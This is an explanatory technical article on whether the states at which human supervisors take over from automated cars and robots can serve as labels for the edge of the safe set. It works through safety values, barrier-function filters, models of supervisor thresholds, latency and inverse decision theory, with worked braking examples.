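# What human takeovers reveal about the boundary of a safe set

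## Safe sets, takeovers and the gap between them

Many robots and automated cars have a human supervisor who can take control at any moment. A takeover is the supervisor's own decision to do so. The machine's computer usually records when the takeover happened and the takeover state, meaning the machine's speed, position and surroundings when control passed to the human. These states are only a partial guide to the limit of safe operation. Engineers would like to use them as labels for that limit because people step in when something is about to go wrong, but people often step in late, and they also step in when nothing is about to go wrong.

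### A car, a truck and 25 meters

A car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stopped truck. Barriers line both sides of the road, so the car can avoid the truck only by braking, at up to 8 m/s². The failure set contains the states that count as harm in themselves, which here means contact with the truck. The safe set contains the states from which some available control can still keep the car out of the failure set. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 400/16 = 25 m. This distance is the true edge, the boundary of the safe set. The driver can still stop in time at 26 m, but at 24 m the car will hit the truck at about 4 m/s even under full braking, although it is still outside the failure set.

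*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes states where failure has already happened from states where it is inevitable. Only the second kind depends on the machine. The position of the truck's bumper doesn't change with the car's speed, but the point where a collision becomes inevitable is about 6 m away from it at 10 m/s and 56 m away at 30 m/s. If a wet road halves the braking, a distance of 25 m becomes 50 m. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the same effect for a small simulated car on a race track, where the safe region shrinks inward from the track's borders as the car's speed rises.

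A safety value turns this into one number for each state, positive inside the safe set, zero at its true edge and negative beyond it. Wang and colleagues get this number by asking how close the system will ever come to the failure set if it uses the best possible control from now on. For the car, the best control is full braking, and the closest approach is the gap left once it has stopped. The safety value is therefore d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the truck. At 20 m/s it is 15 m when the truck is 40 m away, zero at 25 m, and −5 m at 20 m, counting overlap with the truck as negative distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, stresses that the sign alone shows whether the system can avoid failure from a given state.

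Computing the exact safety value becomes very expensive for machines with many moving parts, and engineers often settle for a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state whose sign marks a safe set, though not always the largest one, and which also satisfies a condition on its rate of change. In every state x of that set, some available control must give

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a function that is zero at zero and grows with h. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. The car's safety value passes this test, since under full braking the gap and the stopping distance shrink together and h stays constant.

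Either function can drive a safety filter, a component that changes a controller's action when that action would take the system out of the estimated safe set. The simplest filter does nothing until the car reaches the true edge, 25 m from the truck, and then brakes fully. Wang and colleagues call this design the least restrictive but warn that it can produce jerky motion when the controller keeps pushing toward the edge. A filter built on a barrier function instead picks, at every cycle, the action closest to the controller's own that still meets the rate condition. If α(h) is simply h (in meters and seconds), this filter starts braking a car holding 20 m/s at 45 m. The two filters first intervene 20 m apart, even though both use the exact edge. A record of where the second filter first acts therefore reflects its setting as well as the edge. The same is true of where human supervisors take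 over, but nobody can look up their settings.

### Why ask people at all

The braking car is an easy case because contact is simple to define. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the harder example of tailgating, which most drivers recognize but few could define as a set of distances and speeds. Qadri and colleagues mention terrain that would flip an off-road vehicle. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot must lift a bag without spilling its contents, and failure is defined by a classifier trained on labeled examples of it. In such cases a person's judgment may be the only specification available. Even where the geometry is simple, as with a minimum distance between vehicles, checking the rate condition against the machine's dynamics can be hard. Robey, Hu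 and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* and propose learning the function from the trajectories of an expert, such as a human driver.

There is some theoretical support for this. Qadri and colleagues studied algorithms that watch an expert complete tasks safely and infer what the expert must have been avoiding. They proved that under ideal conditions such an algorithm recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the failure set itself. In the car example, it finds the 25 m line rather than the bumper. But the proof assumes an expert who pursues a known goal as well as the constraint allows, and who therefore uses the whole safe set. Yang and Sibai note that if the expert stays away from safe states for some other reason, the algorithm counts those states as forbidden too. A supervisor with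 a hand near the wheel has many reasons to take over before the car reaches the true edge of the safe set.

Takeovers are also attractive because collecting them takes no extra work. *Arguing Machines* (2017) drew on 420 hours of driving with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and used 6,500 disengagements (moments when the automation stopped driving) to test a method for finding difficult situations. It treated a driver's choice to take back control as a sign of discomfort, not necessarily of danger. California has required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements since 2014. Those companies covered more than 9 million miles on public roads in the year to November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

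### What the log holds and what it leaves out

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, published an unusually full log of 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of cars with assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system disengaged to ten seconds after. It includes video of the road, the car's speed, pedal and steering data, the distance to the vehicle ahead when the sensors found one, and a record of whether the system or the driver had control. Even this log lacks three things that a safety label would need.

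Sorting takeovers by reason takes human judgment. When Wang and Zhou sorted the clips, about 60 percent were turns, lane changes, or stops for things like red lights and stop signs. Those drivers mostly wanted to go somewhere or do something the system could not do. In a blind check of 325 clips, the second label matched the first in 79 percent of cases. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes an earlier attempt on 428 disengagements by 14 Cadillac drivers. The researchers who annotated the recordings classed the reasons for driver-initiated takeovers as strategic, maneuver or control, and the log had no field for these classes.

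The moment when the driver decides to take over is also missing, because no sensor in the car registers it. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the system still counted as engaged. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, but the decision came before even the first movement.

The log also doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had acted, because once the driver brakes, it records the effects of that braking. Wang and Zhou say that their observations cannot establish how a conflict would have developed with the assistance left on. Clips can look nearly identical whether the driver prevented a crash or interrupted a system that was about to brake by itself.

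California's experience shows how much these gaps matter when someone tries to use the counts. The state's earlier rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered both failures that the technology detected and cases where safe operation required the automation to stop driving, so a single count mixed machine faults with human judgment. The DMV said that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records the industry's view that disengagements had no clear link to measuring safety, and the department agreed to drop them. The complaint has substance, although the companies had an obvious interest in losing an unflattering statistic, because a company whose test drivers step in at the slightest doubt would report more disengagements than one with bolder drivers and the same software.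 The rules that the department announced in April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, instead cover system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, all of which describe what the vehicle did.

### Four ways the label moves

Even if careful sorting removes the takeovers made for turns and red lights and leaves only those related to safety, the state at takeover can still be some distance from the safe set's true boundary, for four reasons.

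People act on discomfort, which begins well before danger does. A driver overtaking a cyclist may leave a meter and a half of room where half a meter would avoid contact. *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries* (Bärgman, Smith and Werneke, 2015) distinguishes the comfort-zone boundary, which drivers will not cross without some extra motive, from the safety-zone boundary, the point of no return after which a crash is unavoidable. The safety-zone boundary corresponds to the true edge of the safe set, so a driver who takes over at the comfort-zone boundary does so while still inside the set. The gap between the two boundaries varies. *Drivers overtaking cyclists in the real-world* (2019) found that drivers kept a larger distance at higher speeds but a smaller one while passing if another vehicle was coming the other way. The oncoming vehicle changes how much room drivers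 will accept, even though the room needed to avoid touching the cyclist stays the same.

Latency, the time between the moment a person's threshold is crossed and the recorded takeover, has the opposite effect. A driver who has glanced down at the radio must look up, recognize the brake lights ahead and move a foot to the pedal, while a car going 20 m/s travels 2 m every tenth of a second. In a worsening situation, the recorded state is therefore closer to the true edge than the driver intended, and sometimes beyond it. This distortion is the dangerous one, because a filter based on the recorded state can brake too late. If the takeover is logged at 15 m and an engineer builds a filter that first brakes there, the car will hit the truck at nearly 13 m/s.

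Operators also differ from one another in when they take over. Two driving instructors will not brake at the same point for the same student approaching the same roundabout. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, asked people to decide when to step in as a simulated robot drove toward an obstacle, and fitted a separate boundary to each person. Of eleven boundaries, three resembled the true one and three resembled a boundary computed for an obstacle twice the size. The other five called for gradual turns that began early. The experimenters excluded anyone whose fitted boundary was less cautious than the true one, so the natural spread may well be wider. Differences between operators scatter the takeover states without shifting them in a consistent direction, so a single boundary fitted to all of them may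 not match any one operator's.

Drivers also take over because of what they expect to happen. A driver who sees signs for roadworks takes the wheel 200 m ahead, while the system is still holding its lane well. Unlike discomfort, this caution doesn't require anything to feel wrong in the present state. It leads to takeovers far inside the safe set, often so far that the takeover state has little to do with any edge. Many of these takeovers are unneeded, in the sense that the automated system would have handled the state safely by itself, but some are needed. If an assistance system ignores red lights, for example, a driver who brakes 80 m before the line acts before reaching the true edge but is right to take over. The need for a takeover depends on what the particular system would have done, whereas the true edge depends on the best control anyone could apply.

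These shifts can add up or cancel within a single record, so a cautious driver with slow reactions may happen to take over at the true boundary.

### Three readings of one label

A takeover state might mark the failure set, the true edge of the safe set, or the human's boundary, meaning the states at which a particular person intends to take over. Suppose the log shows a takeover at 40 m from the truck and 20 m/s, where the stopping distance is 25 m. An engineer who reads 40 m as the edge of the failure set will add the stopping distance and build a filter that brakes at 65 m. One who reads it as the true edge will build a filter that brakes at 40 m. Both cars will be safe, but they will brake earlier and drive more slowly than they need to. On the third reading, the 40 m describes the driver. To work out the true edge of 25 m from it, the engineer would have to know the driver's margin,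 which is how far inside the safe set the driver meant to act, and how much of that margin latency used up before the log recorded the takeover.

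## Models that treat a takeover as a noisy threshold crossing

To infer a driver's safety margin from the states in which they took over, an engineer needs a model of how drivers decide to take over. In the simplest model, the driver keeps a rough running estimate of safety and takes over when it drops below a threshold. McPherson and colleagues turned this idea into a model that can be fit to a log. Other researchers model people as judging the machine's next action or the probability of a crash, and a takeover in a safe state means something different under those models.

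### A supervisor who works like a safety filter

McPherson and colleagues assume that a human supervisor behaves much like the simplest safety filter, stepping in only at the edge of the safe set, but relies on an internal model of the machine that may be wrong. For example, a driver who thinks a car brakes at 4 m/s² when it actually brakes at 8 m/s² will expect it to need 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, when it actually needs 25 m. The internal safety value, V_H, is the safety value computed with the dynamics the driver assumes instead of the real ones. The model draws on findings in cognitive science that people predict how objects will move by running a noisy mental simulation, and V_H represents the outcome of that simulation.

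The supervisor also wants a safety margin, and so plans to take over when V_H falls to μ rather than to zero. But people don't act exactly when they plan to, so the actual takeover comes at V_H = μ + w, where w is a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The values of V_H at one person's takeover states should therefore form a bell curve around μ, with about as many early takeovers as late ones.

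### Estimating the margin and the beliefs behind it

Suppose for the moment that the engineer knows V_H, and write V₁, …, V_p for its values at p recorded takeover states. If the takeovers are independent, the logarithm of their likelihood (the probability density of those values under the model) is

log L = −(p/2) log(2πσ²) − Σ(Vᵢ − μ)²/(2σ²).

We find the maximum-likelihood estimates of μ and σ² by setting the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each to zero. For μ, this gives Σ(Vᵢ − μ) = 0, so the estimated margin is the mean of the Vᵢ. For σ², it gives their variance, the average squared distance from that mean.

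V_H is unknown because nobody knows what the driver believes about the car, so McPherson and colleagues test a library of candidate dynamics. Each candidate has its own safety value, and therefore its own mean and variance at the takeover states. Substituting these estimates into the formula gives −(p/2)(log(2πσ̂²) + 1), where σ̂² is the candidate's variance, so the best-fitting candidate is the one whose values vary least. This makes sense because, if a candidate matches the driver's beliefs, takeovers at quite different speeds and distances should all have nearly the same safety value.

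McPherson and colleagues computed a library of candidate safety values in advance, because a safety value usually comes from a heavy numerical calculation and has no formula to differentiate. Their simulated robots moved at constant speed and could only steer, so the candidates differed in the robot's maximum turning rate. For one participant, a maximum of 0.75 fit the takeovers best, although the real maximum was 1.

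The table applies the same procedure to five invented takeovers by one driver who approaches the stopped truck at different speeds. The car actually brakes at 8 m/s², and the library contains three braking rates. The last three columns give the distance to the truck minus the stopping distance, in meters.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance at takeover (m) | Value at 8 m/s² | Value at 4 m/s² | Value at 2 m/s² |
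|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 31 | 22 | 13 | −5 |
| 16 | 42 | 26 | 10 | −22 |
| 20 | 57 | 32 | 7 | −43 |
| 24 | 84 | 48 | 12 | −60 |
| Mean | | 28 | 10 | −26 |
| Standard deviation | | 11.9 | 2.3 | 22.7 |

The 4 m/s² candidate has the highest likelihood, about 3,900 times that of the real braking rate. This driver acts as if the car braked half as hard as it does, and then adds a 10 m margin. At 20 m/s, the driver's boundary is 60 m from the truck, while the true boundary is at 25 m.

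Even in this clean case, dividing by p understates the spread because the sample is small. The usual correction, dividing by p − 1, raises the standard deviation from 2.3 to 2.5 m. Comparing the scatter of different candidates is fair only if their values share a scale. Halving every value of a candidate halves the scatter without moving its boundaries, so the search would rank the halved version higher even though it is no better. The three braking rates avoid this problem because each value changes by one meter for every meter of distance.

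### The assumption that people err on the safe side

McPherson and colleagues also assume that the supervisor is conservative, meaning that every state outside the true safe set is also beyond the human's boundary. Formally, V(x) ≤ 0 implies V_H(x) ≤ μ, where V is the true safety value. Without noise, such a supervisor never lets the machine leave the true safe set.

The assumption enters the estimate as a prior, a weighting of the possible answers before any data come in. The prior gives equal weight to all candidate dynamics whose unsafe region contains the whole of the truly unsafe region, and no weight to the rest. For the car, this rules out any braking rate above 8 m/s². The prior also gives no weight to margins of zero or less, so the estimator replaces a negative mean with zero. The −26 m in the last column of the table would mean that the driver acts only once a crash already looks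 unavoidable to them, which the prior excludes.

That is a fair description of a careful supervisor who knows the machine. But the engineer must already know the true safety value to apply the prior to the dynamics. The method infers the human's boundary from a known edge of the safe set, while someone hoping to find that edge by watching people would need to do the reverse.

The prior also hides the most dangerous kind of supervisor, one who overestimates the brakes. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but the driver still expects 8 m/s² and keeps a 10 m margin. At 20 m/s this driver takes over 35 m from the truck, although the car needs 50 m to stop. Because the prior excludes the driver's actual belief, the best fit among the allowed candidates is 4 m/s². At the five speeds in the table, that candidate gives a mean margin of −8 m, which the estimator raises to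 zero, so the fitted boundary at 20 m/s is 50 m. A filter that brakes there is safe, but the boundary is 15 m too cautious as a description of the driver. Dropping overconfident participants, as McPherson and colleagues did instead of using the prior on the dynamics, also hides them.

### Where to set the filter

This work aimed to stop robots from alarming their supervisors. A robot that swerves only at the true edge looks reckless to a person whose boundary lies further out, and that person will keep taking over from robots that were about to turn anyway. If the robot instead swerves at the human's boundary, a noise-free supervisor who sees it cross that boundary can conclude that it has failed to detect the obstacle, so every takeover is needed.

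With noise, the result depends on the level α at which the filter acts. The robot is still free to enter any state with V_H above α, and the share of takeover states that lie in this permitted region is

1 − Φ((α − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At α = μ the share is exactly one half. However well the engineer has fitted the boundary, half of the states in which the person took over remain open to the robot, because those were the early takeovers. In the example, the takeovers at 12 and 13 m came before a filter set at 10 m would have done anything. Raising the level to μ + 2σ cuts the share to 2.3 percent, so the filter keeps the robot out of about 97 percent of the takeover states. The price in the example is under 5 m of extra distance, since the filter now acts at 64.6 m instead of 60 m when the car is doing 20 m/s.

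The 97 percent figure depends on the values following a bell curve. For an arbitrary distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, we can guarantee only that at most 20 percent of the values lie that far above the mean. Takeovers on real roads are unlikely to follow a bell curve, because precautionary takeovers, like the one before the roadworks, add a long tail on the early side. A few such takeovers also inflate σ and raise the filter's level for every other situation.

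### What the person expects the machine to do

A safety value describes the machine's state, whereas people often take over because of what they think the machine will do next. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method for training robots from takeovers, give the example of a robot arm moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Most people would stop it, because they expect it to knock the jar off. They would be less likely to bother if the jar were plastic. Both the person's prediction and the stakes matter, so Korkmaz and Bıyık put both into the probability of a takeover in state s:

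P(takeover | s) = Σₐ π_h(a | s) Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected to follow from taking action a in state s. π_h(a | s) is the probability that the person would choose action a if they were in control, and it rises exponentially with the action's value. E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of what the person expects the robot to do. They rely on an expectation because they must decide before the robot acts. The last term, c, is the effort of intervening. A formula that passes a difference in value through Φ to get the probability of a choice is called a probit model.

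In an invented example, a car is 100 m from the truck at 20 m/s, far inside the safe set. The driver has one sensible action, braking gently, with a value of 10, and c is 1.5. A driver who trusts the system to slow down in time expects a value of 9.5 from it and takes over with probability Φ(−1), or 16 percent. A driver who suspects that the system hasn't noticed the truck expects only 7 and takes over with probability Φ(1.5), or 93 percent. If the suspicious driver is holding a cup of coffee and c is 3.5, the probability falls to 31 percent. The car's state and its safety value are the same in all three cases.

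On this account, a takeover shows that the person thought they could do enough better than the machine to be worth the trouble. A takeover in a safe state is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and it may give no information about the edge of the safe set. The person may expect harm several seconds ahead, or may expect none. Q counts progress on the task as well as safety, so a driver stuck behind a slow truck may take over just to pass it. Conversely, a person may leave the machine in control very close to the true edge if they are confident that it is about to brake.

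Korkmaz and Bıyık built the formula to train robots. The probability of each human action depends on its value, so they can replace differences in Q with differences in the logarithms of those probabilities, and the method needs no reward function. One neural network learns to act as the person would, and another learns what the person expects of the robot. Both also learn from the stretches without takeovers, on the assumption that someone who leaves the robot alone finds its behavior good enough. On a real arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole, the method reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while rival imitation methods improved little. It also came first or tied for first in four simulated tasks, but the takeovers in those tasks came from simulated people who followed the formula, so the results don't test whether real people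 follow it.

The model was tested on ten real people, who supervised the same arm and took control roughly 30 to 40 percent of the time. It predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that never predicted one. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, criticize Korkmaz and Bıyık for not checking whether the model reflects how people actually decide. That is a little harsh given the ten participants, but beating two weak predictors is weak evidence. Korkmaz and Bıyık also set the effort term, c, by hand rather than measuring it. Its value ranged from 3 to 150 depending on the task, partly because the log-probabilities of different policies have different scales.

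They also concede that the formula uses only the current state and assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. Using only the current state looks like a real weakness. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that the robot's momentary action was about equally good in states where people took over and states where they did not, and that stalled progress separated the two much better. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald likewise conclude from 3,585 corrections by 120 people that the history of the robot's motion matters. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the simpler model they beat also had access to the history but lacked their model's variety of features, such as whether the robot was heading straight for its goal.

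### Where the threshold comes from

Decision theory offers a reason why a person draws the line in a particular place, which μ and c do not explain. Let p be the probability of harm if the person does nothing, H the loss from that harm and A the loss from taking over. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pH and taking over has a certain loss of A, so a person who minimizes expected loss takes over when pH > A, that is, when p > A/H.

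For a driver with a hand already near the wheel, A is tiny. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as the bother of taking over, the driver should take over once the probability of a crash reaches 0.1 percent. At that threshold, 999 in 1,000 takeovers will be unneeded, even though all of them are sensible. A log full of unneeded takeovers is therefore poor evidence that the driver was nervous or misjudged the danger.

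The same reasoning can produce a margin. Suppose a driver estimates that r meters of room will be left if they wait for one more look at the road, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 m. The chance that waiting uses up all the room is then Φ(−r/5). The driver should act once this chance reaches A/H, which happens when r is about 10 m if A/H is 1/50, and about 15 m if it is 1/1000. The margin grows with the stakes and with the driver's uncertainty, even though the true edge does not move.

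In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) studied the reverse problem, known as inverse decision theory, of what an observer can learn from a person's yes-or-no decisions about the losses that person assigns to the outcomes. There are four outcomes, since the person may act or not and action may be needed or not. Laidlaw and Russell proved that the four losses affect the decision only through a single number between 0 and 1. If a takeover incurs a loss A whether or not it was needed, and always prevents a harm with loss H, that number is A/H. The best rule is to act whenever the probability of harm is at least that high.

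An observer can therefore find the ratio by looking for the probability at which the person switches from leaving things alone to acting. To estimate it to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ)/(kε)

decisions, where k measures how densely the observed cases cluster around the threshold. With cases spread evenly over all probabilities (k = 1), 74 decisions locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Telling a threshold of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 500 takes much finer resolution. An ε of 0.0005 calls for about 7,400 decisions at the same density, although ordinary driving does supply plenty of low-risk moments.

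If the right decision is always obvious, k is zero, and Laidlaw and Russell proved that no number of observations will then reveal the costs. Everybody brakes when the system has plainly missed a truck, and nobody brakes for an empty road, so neither case distinguishes a cautious driver from a bold one. The informative cases are the borderline ones where drivers disagree, but an engineer cleaning up safety labels would be tempted to throw those out. The observer also needs to see similar cases in which the person chose not to take over.

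The theory also covers some kinds of bad judgment, such as that of a driver who ignores the road surface but otherwise decides well. If the observer knows which information the driver ignores, the observer needs about the same number of decisions to recover the costs. If not, the observer can still recover them under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

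Two assumptions limit how useful this is for takeovers. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer already knows the true probability of harm in each case, which is close to what engineers want to learn from the takeovers. They also treat each decision as a one-off, whereas a driver who is unsure at 60 m can look again at 50 m. While the car is well inside the safe set, waiting adds little risk and may resolve the driver's doubt, so a patient driver can look like one who cares less about crashing.

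### What counts as noise, and the missing delay

McPherson and colleagues attribute their noise to "observation error or variability in reaction time." Observation error can make a takeover early or late, but reaction time can only make it late. An error term centered on zero can absorb the variation in a person's reaction time but not its average, which makes the estimated margin too small. If the car holds a speed v during a latency τ, V_H falls by vτ between the decision and the recorded takeover, so the recorded value is about μ − vτ + w. With a latency of half a second, the loss is 4 m at 8 m/s and 12 m at 24 m/s. Because the loss grows with speed, it can also bias the search over the library, making drivers look more confident in their brakes than they are.

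A smaller distortion is in the opposite direction. In the model, the supervisor draws a new error at every safety judgment, but the estimator treats each takeover as a single draw around μ. During a slow approach, the supervisor makes many judgments and one large error is enough to trigger a takeover, so takeovers come earlier than μ on average.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula makes the choice itself random, so two identical moments can lead to different decisions, and each decision takes effect in the same time step. Leaving out latency does more harm here because the method treats the absence of a takeover as approval. If a driver takes a second to react to a mistake, the system's behavior during that second enters the training data as acceptable to the driver. Laidlaw and Russell's main model has no random noise and does not represent time. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*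 (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models lateness explicitly, but as a higher threshold on accumulated error rather than as time that passes after the threshold is crossed.

Psychologists who model reaction times usually separate the time a person takes to decide from the time taken to see and move. In an evidence accumulation model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary, and many versions add a "non-decision time" for seeing and moving. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to braking, crossing and steering, 14 of which include this delay. Five of the seven publications that compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold favored accumulation, though several of these share data or authors. The review excluded studies of takeovers from automation. Bontje and colleagues also warn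 that when a model is fitted, changes in the delay, the boundary and the rate of accumulation can offset one another, so adding a latency term to a takeover model would not guarantee a trustworthy estimate of the latency.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, fit an accumulation model to takeovers, using 44 simulator runs in which drivers took control 29 times. The evidence in their model is the difference between the automation's spacing and speed and what the driver would have chosen, plus some time pressure. It includes no safety value, so a driver can reach the threshold after a long stretch of safe but unfamiliar driving. The equations also have no separate term for the driver's reaction, so the model assigns a driver who is slow to press the button a higher threshold or a lower rate of accumulation.

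## What takeover data alone can and cannot identify

A driver who is slow to react and a driver who is bold can leave the same takeover record, because both take control when the car is already close to a truck. Whether an engineer can tell them apart depends on which situations the log covers.

### A cautious driver who reacts late

Take again the driver who trusts only 4 m/s² of the car's 8 m/s² of braking, this time with no extra margin. The driver means to take over v²/8 from the truck, while the true edge is at v²/16. But the driver also takes 1 s to react, and in that second the car covers v meters, so the log records the takeover at a distance of

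v²/8 − v.

| Speed (m/s) | Driver's boundary (m) | Recorded takeover (m) | True edge (m) | Recorded minus true (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | −3.75 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 25 | +5 |
| 30 | 112.5 | 82.5 | 56.25 | +26.25 |

At 20 m/s the driver takes over 5 m before the true edge of the safe set, and the car stops in time. At 10 m/s the same driver, with the same beliefs and reactions, takes over 2.5 m from the truck. The true edge is 6.25 m from the truck, so the car hits it at 7.7 m/s even under full braking. The bias changes sign because distrusting the brakes adds a distance that grows with the square of the speed, while latency removes a distance that grows only in proportion to the speed.

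No fixed correction can repair these data. Moving every takeover state 5 m closer to the truck would fix the label at 20 m/s but make the one at 10 m/s worse. Checking the labels at only one speed can also mislead. At 16 m/s the two errors cancel, so the driver appears to mark the true edge exactly, but a filter built from the same driver's labels at 10 m/s would brake too late.

### Separating caution from latency

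Takeovers at a single speed cannot separate caution from latency. At 20 m/s, a driver with no delay who trusts 6.67 m/s² of braking takes over 30 m from the truck, and so does a more cautious driver who wants the car to start braking at 50 m but reacts late. A thousand more takeovers at that speed would not distinguish the two, yet a car that starts braking at 30 m would satisfy only the first driver.

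A second speed settles it. At 10 m/s the prompt driver takes over at 7.5 m and the late one at 2.5 m. If b is the braking rate a driver trusts and τ is the latency, the recorded distance is d = v²/(2b) − vτ. Dividing by v gives

d/v = v/(2b) − τ.

The left side is the time until contact if the car holds its speed. Plotted against speed, it forms a straight line whose slope gives b and whose intercept gives τ. The late driver's times are 1.5 s at 20 m/s and 0.25 s at 10 m/s, so the slope is 0.125 and b is 4 m/s². The intercept is −1 s, which is the latency with its sign reversed.

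Real takeovers scatter around such a line, and the range of speeds then matters more than the number of takeovers. If the time until contact varies by 0.3 s between takeovers, an engineer needs about 45 takeovers at each of 10 and 20 m/s to estimate the latency with a standard error of 0.1 s. With speeds of 18 and 20 m/s, it takes about 1,600 at each. Each extra unknown also requires data from more speeds. A driver who counts on braking at 3 m/s², keeps an extra margin of 8.3 m and reacts 2.25 s late would match the late driver at both 10 and 20 m/s. Only a third speed would distinguish them. At 30 m/s, the first would take over at 91 m and the late driver at 82.5 m.

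The same reasoning works for any safety value that changes smoothly. In terms of the driver's own safety value V_H and intended margin μ, the recorded takeover comes at

V_H ≈ μ + τ · dV_H/dt.

For a car holding its speed, the rate is −v, which gives the loss of vτ described earlier. The formula is approximate because it treats the rate as constant during the delay. An engineer can apply it to the library of candidate dynamics that McPherson and colleagues search by fitting a line to each candidate's values instead of taking their mean. Acceleration also changes the rate. If the car is gaining speed at 2 m/s² as it passes 20 m/s, the late driver's safety value falls by about 30 m per second instead of 20, because the expected stopping distance grows while the gap shrinks.

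Pain researchers have used this method on real people. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010), in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, heated volunteers' skin with a laser that each volunteer switched off on feeling pain. The skin kept warming during the volunteer's delay, so the final temperature overshot the real threshold, and a stronger beam overshot it further. Under a steady beam, the square of the temperature rise grows in proportion to time, at a rate α that depends on the laser's power. Therefore

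(final rise)² = (threshold rise)² + latency × α,

and a straight line through the results at several powers gives both the threshold and the latency. Plaghki and colleagues could also work out nerve conduction speeds, 13 and 0.8 m/s for two kinds of pain fiber, which is a physical check that takeover data lack.

Their results also show that two systems signal painful heat, and the one that responds to fast heating has a threshold 2.5 to 3 °C higher than the one that responds to slow heating. Changing the heating rate can therefore change which threshold the experimenter is measuring. Something similar could happen with a driver who thinks about a distant truck during a slow approach but reacts by reflex in a fast one, in which case a single line fitted to both kinds of takeover would not describe either kind correctly.

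*Orofacial quantitative sensory testing* explains that clinics often raise the temperature slowly, at around 1 °C per second, so that reaction time hardly matters. This doesn't carry over to braking, because the speed of approach also determines where the boundary of the safe set is. Halving the speed halves the distance travelled during the reaction time but cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

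A better option may be to keep reaction time out of the measurement. *Overcoming pain thresholds with multilevel models* describes a method in which people receive fixed stimuli above and below the pain threshold, the intensity they call painful half the time, and report after each one whether it hurt. An engineer could likewise pause a simulation at chosen distances and ask supervisors whether they would want control at that point. But the sessions would be long and tiring, and people answering at leisure may not draw the line where they draw it while driving.

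### When the separation fails

The formula for d assumes that drivers don't allow for their own latency. A driver who knows they need a second to react can start a second earlier, which adds vτ to the intended distance and cancels the distance lost to latency. The line then passes through zero, and the engineer concludes that the driver has no latency. In general, takeovers reveal only the difference between a driver's latency and the time the driver allows for it.

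There is some evidence that people do leave themselves extra time. In *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project*, Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues (2003) had drivers on a test track approach a mock-up of a car's rear end and brake hard at the last possible second. The drivers knew what was coming, and they were driving manually, so these were not takeovers. According to the equation fitted to their braking, they began to brake when stopping in time required a deceleration of 0.27 g from 30 mph and 0.38 g from 60 mph, or about 33 m and 95 m from a stationary target. The two-speed calculation then gives a trusted braking rate of 6.3 m/s² and a latency of −1.4 s. A negative latency is impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The simplest explanation is that the drivers allowed about 1.4 s more than their reactions took.

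Kiefer and colleagues combined reaction times from earlier experiments, in which the danger came as a surprise, with braking levels from the last-second trials. Measuring latency separately in this way is safer than inferring it from the last-second trials, provided that it is the same in both settings.

The driver's latency may not be the same at both speeds. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) studied recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes and found that drivers reacted faster when the vehicle ahead was growing faster in their view. Suppose the late driver's latency is 1 s at 10 m/s but 0.7 s at 20 m/s. The takeover at 20 m/s then comes at 36 m instead of 30 m. The two-speed calculation gives a latency of 1.3 s, longer than either of the real ones, and a trusted braking rate of 3.2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

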